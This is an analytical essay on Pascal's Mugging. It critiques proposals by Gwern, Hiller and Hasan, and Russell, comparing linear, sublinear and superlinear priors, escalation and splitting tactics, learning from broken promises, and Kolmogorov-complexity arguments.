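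It is often a mistake to add the probabilities Pascal gives to the mugger's different promises. Only one offer will be made, so the chances of the different offers must add up to 1. The chances that the mugger would keep each promise if he made it need not, because an honest mugger with unlimited powers would keep a promise of 10 units and would also have kept a promise of 20. Pascal can give each of these conditional claims the same chance, 10^−16, without contradiction, just as he can think that a friend would repay a loan of $10 and would also repay a loan of $20. Those chances add up to infinity, but their sum isn't the probability of anything.

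Gwern also recalls hearing that there is no uniform way to pick a random whole number. That is true under the standard axioms of probability, which require the probabilities to sum to one. If every number had the same positive probability, the sum would be infinite, and if every number had probability zero, the sum would be zero. So the agent can't treat all numbers as equally likely, but it can still expect small promises more often than large ones, which is sensible when someone has to say the number aloud.

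### Chaitin's constant

In the other attempt, Gwern treats the mugger as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and rewrites every such machine so that it halts if it delivers the reward and runs forever if it doesn't. Finding the fraction of muggers that deliver is then like finding Chaitin's constant, the probability that a program written by flipping a coin for each bit will eventually halt. No program can compute that number to arbitrary accuracy. Gwern rejects decision procedures that require uncomputable numbers, and concludes that the probability has to depend on the details of the offer.

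Chaitin's constant is nevertheless a definite number between 0 and 1, and a computer can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−k to a running total whenever a program of length k halts. The total approaches the constant, although nobody can tell in general how far it still has to go. The mugger needs only a lower bound of this kind. A short program that pays out whatever number it is given is easy to write, and that program alone guarantees that some positive fraction of machines would deliver. A mugger who knows a lower bound on his own credibility can promise enough to make up for how small it is.

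Hearing the offer doesn't make the problem any more computable. No algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will pay out exactly 100 quadrillion units, just as none can decide whether it will keep its promises in general. The same is true of whether a friend, modelled as an arbitrary machine, will repay $20. Gwern's fallback is that the argument rules out only perfect decisions, but this gives no special reason to wait for the offer.

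### A world inside a larger world

Gwern hoped that the impossibility argument would also deal with versions of the problem that have no mugger. Imagine an agent in a universe where the best achievable outcome is worth 1 trillion units. Someone suggests that this universe may be a simulation and that the real one could be big enough to offer 1 trillion squared. Gwern says the agent should not drop everything to search for a way out, because it has no evidence of a simulation or of any particular size for the world outside. If it assigned any probability, it would be claiming information about things beyond all of its theories and data. If the stars began to flash in choreographed patterns, or the agent ran simulations of its own and drew conclusions from them, it could reasonably start searching.

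If the argument worked, it would block this kind of mugging however slowly probabilities fall as rewards grow, because the agent would have no probability to multiply by the enormous reward. But then the agent could not learn from the flashing stars. Evidence changes a credence by multiplying the odds the agent already had, so to learn from the stars it must have given the simulation some chance beforehand. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of finding the way out would be worth 10^15 units, a thousand times the best outcome in its own universe. Gwern is right that a bare suggestion is poor evidence for any particular size of outer world, but the agent can spread its credence over many sizes and still face the same difficulty.

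### Many muggers

*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) continues Bostrom's dialogue with a Pascal who is slower to answer. The mugger concedes that Pascal may name some odds now and lower them once he hears the promise, since the promise is new information. On this view, Pascal can coherently answer first, as long as he doesn't treat his answer as final. He still refuses to name a lower limit, because the mugger could always promise something less likely.

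The mugger asks instead for a formula that gives a probability for every possible promise. Pascal says that his chance of receiving x promised days of bliss is

1 ÷ (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will keep his promise at about one in a billion for a single day, and for very large promises it falls in inverse proportion to their size. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1/2^x. The expected value of the offer is then about two billionths of a day, so Pascal keeps his wallet.

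The mugger then introduces his Boss, who will have 2^x other muggers silently promise x days whenever he would promise x days. The extra muggers cancel the 1/2^x, so each possible promise of a large number of days now adds about a millionth of a day to the total. Since there are infinitely many possible promises, the total is infinite. Pascal objects that the Boss is almost certainly fictional, but dividing an infinite total by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite. Pascal can switch to a formula that falls exponentially, but the mugger fairly asks why he didn't use that one before. If Pascal refuses to give any formula, he has to wonder whether he can assign probabilities to anything. This last difficulty also applies to Gwern's impossibility argument.

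Hiller and Hasan's solution resembles the "many gods" reply to Pascal's Wager. A stranger points out that another person in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days precisely because he refused to pay. The mugger has drawn attention to the fantastic things that could happen if Pascal pays, but equally fantastic things could happen if he doesn't. Pascal can pair off possibilities that have the same reward and probability, and ignore them. He should still take ordinary small risks seriously. Stepping away from the mugger lowers his chance of getting knocked out, and no matching possibility offsets that.

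Yudkowsky still rejects this kind of reply in *Pascal's Muggle*, because the pairing has to be exact and the mugger's word seems to favour paying. Hiller and Hasan answer that his word counts against him, because a being with such powers would hardly bother asking for a wallet. This is a good reason to doubt that he has powers, but it makes every miracle he might perform less likely, including any after a refusal. If he does have powers, he still seems more likely to reward the person who pays, as he said he would. Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that if the two sides don't balance, Pascal should perhaps take the offer.

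### Planning for the next mugger

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) asks whether it would help to decide on a policy before Pascal meets a mugger. Pascal has already lost one wallet, and his friend Arnauld warns him that a gang of muggers is looking for people like him. Planning alone changes nothing, because if Pascal expects to judge tomorrow's probabilities correctly, he should by his present standards accept every offer that will look good tomorrow.

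But he may judge them badly. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and the other half a 10^−20 chance, and Pascal can do no better than guess which kind he has met. Whatever he guesses, the average chance is about 5 × 10^−17. The mugger asks for his estimate and then promises enough to give him an apparent return of 50% on a wallet worth one happy day:

| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Expected days, allowing for error | Plan |
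|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | about 0.75 | refuse |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 | accept |

So Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. This is less mad than it sounds, because a very low estimate of the chance that a mugger will keep his promise is probably too low, and the mugger has made the promise large enough to offset that estimate.

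In a more realistic model, Pascal's errors follow a bell curve measured in powers of ten. He expects the true chance to be around 10^−16, give or take two powers of ten, and his estimates are typically off by three. Arnauld calculates that Pascal should divide an estimate of 10^−12 by 225, which would protect him from a mugger offering a hundredfold return but not from one offering a thousandfold. That figure appears to be wrong. On the stated assumptions, when Pascal estimates 10^−12, the true chance averages about 2.6 × 10^−12, because the few cases in which it is far higher account for most of the average. Pascal should therefore raise this estimate slightly and lower only estimates above roughly 4 × 10^−12.

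Either way, the correction is finite, and Russell's characters accept that some extreme offers will still succeed. They think the exercise helps more when donors compare malaria nets with speculative projects, where nobody is adjusting the promised benefit to exploit the estimate. It fails against a mugger because Pascal bases his estimates on how the man looks and never on how much he promises.

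## How fast the probability should fall

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern proposes assigning lower probabilities to larger promises. A sublinear prior shrinks more slowly than the promise grows, a linear prior shrinks in exact proportion, and a superlinear prior shrinks faster. Gwern argues that a mugger can always beat an agent with a sublinear or superlinear prior, and that an agent with a linear prior has the fewest problems.

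### Raising the promise

Suppose a sublinear agent puts its probability of receiving a promised R units at 1 ÷ (1,000,000 × √R). The mugger asks for 20 units and promises 100 trillion. The probability is one in 10 trillion, so the promise has an expected value of 10 and the agent refuses. The mugger then promises 10 quadrillion, a hundred times as much. The probability falls only tenfold, so the expected value rises to 100 and the agent pays.

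Gwern adds that learning from experience does not protect this agent. If it lowers its odds a thousandfold after the mugger fails to pay, he can multiply the promised sum by a million and the agent will accept his offer again.

This tactic, escalation, fails against some priors that fall more slowly than the promise grows. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal puts his chance of receiving x days at 1 ÷ (10^6 × (x + 1,000)). When the promise doubles from 1,000 days to 2,000, the probability drops by only a third, so the offer's expected value rises, but it can never exceed a millionth of a day. A ceiling on probability times promise protects an agent from escalation, and a linear or superlinear prior is one way to get that ceiling.

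In August 2010 a Less Wrong user reached almost the same condition in a discussion with Gwern. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that someone who threatens an amount of harm H can inflict it is

P(can | threatens) = P(threatens | can) × P(can) ÷ P(threatens)

The user saw no reason for the chance of hearing the threat to shrink much as the threatened harm H grows, since anyone can say "3^^^3". Whether the expected harm has a limit therefore depends on how fast P(can), the prior chance that a person has the power to cause that much harm, falls as H grows. If it falls at least as fast as 1/H, the expected harm stays below some limit. Otherwise, a mugger can name an H large enough for the expected harm to outweigh whatever he demands.

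Only the rate at which the probability falls for enormous promises matters here. Gwern's original essay briefly considers a probability that falls at some other rate for ordinary sums and then linearly once the promise reaches the total wealth of the Earth, but Gwern could not tell where the switch should happen.

### Two thousand pennies

Promising more doesn't work on a superlinear agent, because each larger promise is worth less to it than the one before. Gwern's mugger therefore asks for a penny instead of $20, and mentions that he will ask for another penny 1,999 times.

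Suppose the mugger promises a hundred times whatever he takes, and the agent puts its chance of receiving R dollars at 0.02/R². If he asks for $20 at once, he promises $2,000. The agent gives this a 5 in a billion chance, so the promise is worth a thousandth of a cent. If he asks for a penny, he promises $1. The agent gives this a 2% chance, so the promise is worth two cents. The agent therefore refuses to hand over $20 at once but accepts 2,000 penny deals, which add up to the same $20 handed over and the same $2,000 promised.

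The agent could make itself more suspicious of small promises, for example by setting the probability to 0.005/R². It would then turn down a dollar for a penny, but the mugger could offer ten cents for a tenth of a penny. The agent would give that a 50% chance and accept, and after 20,000 such deals the mugger would have his $20. Capping the probability at 0.5% wouldn't help, because the mugger could offer a dollar for a tenth of a penny, and the offer would still have an expected value of half a cent.

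### The price matters too

Gwern claims that splitting cannot touch a linear prior, but whether that is true depends on what the prior is linear in. The original essay describes an agent that expects the same amount from every deal. It gives a promise of 10 quadrillion a chance of one in a quadrillion, and a promise of 1,000 quadrillion a chance of one in 100 quadrillion, so both are worth 10. As a formula, this is

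p = c/R

Here c is the constant amount the agent expects, and each offer is worth c minus its price. If c is 90 cents, the agent refuses to pay $20, since it would expect to lose $19.10. But it expects to gain 89 cents on every penny deal, so it accepts all 2,000. Splitting works on this agent as it did on the superlinear one.

No prior that depends only on the promise can resist both escalation and splitting. If an agent gives smaller promises a higher probability, the mugger can split a promise of R into n equal parts. Together, the parts are worth R times the probability of a promise of R/n, while the whole is worth R times the lower probability of a promise of R. At a price between these two values, the agent refuses the whole but accepts the parts. The agent can avoid this only by giving all promises the same probability, but then the mugger can succeed by promising more, as he does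 with Bostrom's Pascal.

Gwern's follow-up message seems to have a different rule in mind. An agent with a constant of 0.9 accepts no muggings, because it expects every deal to lose money, while an agent with a constant of 1.1 accepts them all. A formula that behaves this way is

p = k × price/R

The expected gain is now (k − 1) × price. No matter how the mugger divides the deal, the total price and total expected gain stay the same. Raising the promised reward, R, doesn't help him either, because R cancels out.

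But this formula is not the only one that survives both tactics. Splitting a deal leaves the ratio of price to promise unchanged, so it cannot fool any agent whose probability depends only on that ratio. One such rule squares the ratio, which makes it superlinear in the promise:

| Probability of payment | Expected gain, $20 for $2,000 | Expected gain, 2,000 deals of 1¢ for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02/R² | −$20.00 | +$20.00 |
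| 0.9/R | −$19.10 | +$1,780.00 |
| 0.9 × price/R | −$2.00 | −$2.00 |
| 1.1 × price/R | +$2.00 | +$2.00 |
| 1.2 × (price/R)² | −$19.76 | −$19.76 |

The squared rule even gives more sensible results than the linear one. If someone asks to borrow $20 and promises to return $22, the agent in the last row thinks repayment is about 99% likely and lends the money, but it would refuse to lend $20 for a promised $2,000. An agent using the linear rule, k × price/R, has to accept both offers if k is above 1 and refuse both if k is below 1. The splitting argument is therefore no reason to choose the linear rule over steeper ones.

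Every rule of this kind also has the strange consequence that a stranger making the same promise becomes more believable by demanding more money. Suppose he promises $2,000 and k is 0.9. If he asks for a penny, the agent thinks he has a 0.00045% chance of paying, but if he asks for $20, the chance is 0.9%, which is 2,000 times higher. If he asks for nothing, the agent is certain that he won't pay. People distrust offers that seem too good to be true, but rarely in exact proportion to how good the offer is.

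### Judging the series as a package

A simpler defence for the superlinear agent is to judge all of one mugger's offers together. The mugger has announced that he will ask 2,000 times, so he is promising $2,000 in total. The agent that uses 0.02/R² can give the whole series a probability of 5 in a billion and refuse.

The agent does almost as well if the mugger keeps his plan secret. Once it has accepted one penny deal, it has a 2% chance of a dollar, worth two cents. A second deal would raise the total promise to $2 but lower the chance to 0.5%, so the two deals together would be worth only one cent. The agent would be paying a penny to make its position worse, so it refuses the second deal.

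This defence assumes that the mugger will keep all his promises or none. If each penny deal had its own independent 2% chance of success, the agent should take them all, because it would collect about $40 for its $20. The agent is right to value 2,000 independent chances at a dollar differently from one chance at $2,000, so splitting the deal this way is more than the change of labels that Gwern describes.

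The agent has to work out which offers belong together. If 2,000 members of a gang each ask for a penny and hide their connection, the agent may pay them all. But that is a problem of detecting fraud, and it arises because the agent doesn't know the offers are connected. Once it knows, splitting gives Gwern no reason to reject superlinear priors.

### Learning from broken promises

Gwern admits that the linear agent could do worse than the others if its constant, k, is a bad one. In the follow-up message, he argues that the agent can fix this by learning. Each time the mugger fails to deliver, the agent lowers k, until it reaches "the magic 1" and the agent begins to refuse. Its losses are therefore finite, and Gwern concludes that the starting constant doesn't matter.

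The idea goes back to a discussion in August 2010, where Gwern suggested that if an agent cannot be perfect, it must choose which mistakes to make. Linear scaling would mean accepting the loss of a fixed amount to muggers. Gwern matched superlinear scaling with never missing a genuine offer and sublinear scaling with never being fooled, but these two seem to be swapped. He added that the details needed work.

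One missing detail is the size of each loss. With k at 1.1, the agent expects to gain a tenth of whatever it pays, so it prefers larger deals. If it owns 20,000 units and the mugger asks for all of them, it expects a gain of 2,000 and hands them over. Even if it then learns to refuse such deals, it has already lost everything. Another user in the 2010 discussion pointed out that someone who gives everything to the first mugger also cannot pay a genuine one who comes later.

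Gwern also gives no formula for how quickly k should shrink. Suppose the agent wonders whether the right constant for muggers in general is 1.1 or 0.9, and one of them offers 100 quadrillion for 20. The chance of payment is 2.2 × 10^−16 if the constant is 1.1 and 1.8 × 10^−16 if it is 0.9. Failure to pay is almost certain either way, so seeing it hardly helps the agent choose between the two. By Bayes' theorem, it would take about 17 quadrillion failures to double the odds in favour of 0.9. If the muggers offered a dollar for a penny instead, it would take about 340. A mugger can therefore slow the agent's learning by promising more, and under the linear rule a bigger promise doesn't lower the expected value of his offer.

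Learning works much better if the agent is judging one particular man who either keeps all his promises or none, because a single broken promise then exposes him. But he can still make many deals before he has to deliver on any of them, or promise a reward in another world, where the agent will never find out whether he delivered it. Similarly, Yudkowsky's mugger threatens people outside the Matrix, where the agent can't check on them.

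An agent that starts with k below 1 has the opposite problem. It never accepts an offer, so it never learns from its own deals that some muggers pay. Gwern answers that a mugger who really is a "Dark Lord of the Matrix" can offer a little proof. This helps when the mugger is willing to demonstrate his powers, but an agent with any of the other priors could learn from the demonstration too.

A mugger's broken promise doesn't have to lower the odds that the next mugger is genuine. In the original essay, Gwern imagines a perverse god who controls most of the utility in the universe and sends out a fixed number of muggers, exactly one of whom will keep his promise. If there are 1,000 muggers, the first has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being genuine, but after 999 failures the last is certain to be. Gwern sets the example aside because one can just as easily imagine a universe in which the odds get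 worse as time runs out. Still, whether a broken promise should make the agent more suspicious depends on what it already believes about muggers.

The *‘decision theory’ directory* lists Gwern's later page on the problem as *Solving Pascal's Mugging With Dynamic Programming*. Dynamic programming is a method for planning a series of decisions by working backwards from the last one.

### Does a number's size equal its complexity?

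Even if the linear rule worked perfectly, an agent would need a reason to believe it other than its convenience. In the August 2010 discussion, Gwern called linear scaling an apparently arbitrary procedure that happened to avoid three problems. In a comment on another post, *Pascal's Mugging - Penalizing the prior probability?*, Gwern admitted to still lacking a satisfactory argument and offered an intuition about Kolmogorov complexity instead. The same text now appears in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*.

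There are only so many short programs, so most outputs need long ones. Which outputs get the short programs depends on the language, just as a program that compresses pictures well may do badly with music. Ordinary mathematical notation has a short expression for 3^^^^3, but in other languages its description could be 3^^^^3 symbols long or longer. Gwern's intuition is that if we average over all languages, the short and long descriptions balance, and the average length is 3^^^^3. A number's complexity would then equal its size, and the mugger could no longer name a huge number with a short description.

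This would give the wrong prior even if the average came out as Gwern hopes. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) uses the standard formula, in which an output whose shortest description is N bits long has a prior of about 2^−N. A linear prior gives a promise of N units a probability of 1/N, which corresponds to a description of only log₂ N bits, or about 20 bits for a million units. A million-bit description would make the prior 2^−1,000,000, or about 10^−301,030. Gwern's average would therefore produce an extremely superlinear prior, the kind Gwern rejects because of splitting.

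A better version of the argument would use the 20 bits. Writing a number N in binary takes about log₂ N digits, and most numbers have no description much shorter than that. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, at most a fraction 2^(m−n) of the strings of n bits have a description of m bits or fewer. For example, at most about one in a million 100-bit strings can be described in 80 bits or fewer. So complexity does give a typical number N a prior close to 1/N.

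But the mugger doesn't choose a typical number. Gwern mentions a 475-byte C program by Fabrice Bellard that computes the prime 2^6,972,593 − 1, which has more than two million digits. The program is 3,800 bits long, so the prior is at least about 2^−3,800, while a linear prior would be about 2^−6,972,593. The towers in the mugging are far more extreme, since even a small Turing machine can compute 3^^^3, as Yudkowsky notes in *Pascal's Muggle*.

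Changing the language cannot remove the problem for good. A Less Wrong user replied to Gwern that what is simple in one language is usually fairly simple in another, because one can write an interpreter that translates between them. The interpreter adds a fixed number of bits to every description. That number may be very large if someone has designed the language to give 3^^^^3 a long description, but it doesn't grow with the size of the promise, so the mugger can add arrows until the extra bits no longer matter.

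Another user thought it would be odd for "googol minus 17" to be simpler than "googol" (10^100) in almost any set of languages. Gwern saw nothing odd about it, since the mugging would fail if complexity always rose with size. But complexity can't always rise with size in a language that can express every program, because such a language always has short programs for some numbers that are vastly larger than others that need long programs.

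The average is also undefined until someone assigns each language a weight. Gwern pairs every language that makes the description shorter than 3^^^^3 with one that makes it longer by the same amount. Other pairings would give other averages, and the argument contains no reason to prefer this one. There is also no obvious best language to use instead. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, still ask whether people could agree on one, sixty years after Kolmogorov's definition.

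In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried a natural way of assigning the weights, imagining universal computers that randomly emulate one another, on the idea that an unnatural computer should be hard to emulate and so should come up less often. If the process settled down, the share of time spent on each computer would be its weight. Müller proved that it never settles down when all computers are included, and argued that every other attempt would probably fail for the same reason. Restricting the process to a smaller class of computers can help, but then someone has to choose the class.

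### Adding up the possibilities

A linear prior limits the expected value of any single promise, but not the total over all possible rewards. In the St. Petersburg game, for example, the prizes double ($2, $4, $8 and so on) while their probabilities halve (1/2, 1/4, 1/8), so the fall is exactly linear and every prize adds $1 to the expected value. The total has no limit, although it grows slowly. If the bank could pay out at most a googol dollars, the game would be worth only a little over $330.

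This doesn't matter when one mugger makes one promise. Under the rule p = c/R, any promise he makes has an expected value of c, so his offer has the same expected value before he speaks. But an agent deciding whether to hand over its wallet should also consider rewards nobody has mentioned. If it thinks paying might bring 2 units, or 4, or 8, and so on, with probabilities inversely proportional to the rewards, it faces the same endless sum. De Blanc's theorems concern a sum of this kind.

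A slightly steeper fall is enough to fix the problem. If the chances are 1/R^1.1 instead of 1/R, each doubling of the prize adds about 7% less to the total than the one before, and the total comes to about 14. Gwern's only objection to such a prior is that the mugger can split the deal, but a rule that uses (price/R)^1.1 is just as safe from splitting as the linear one.
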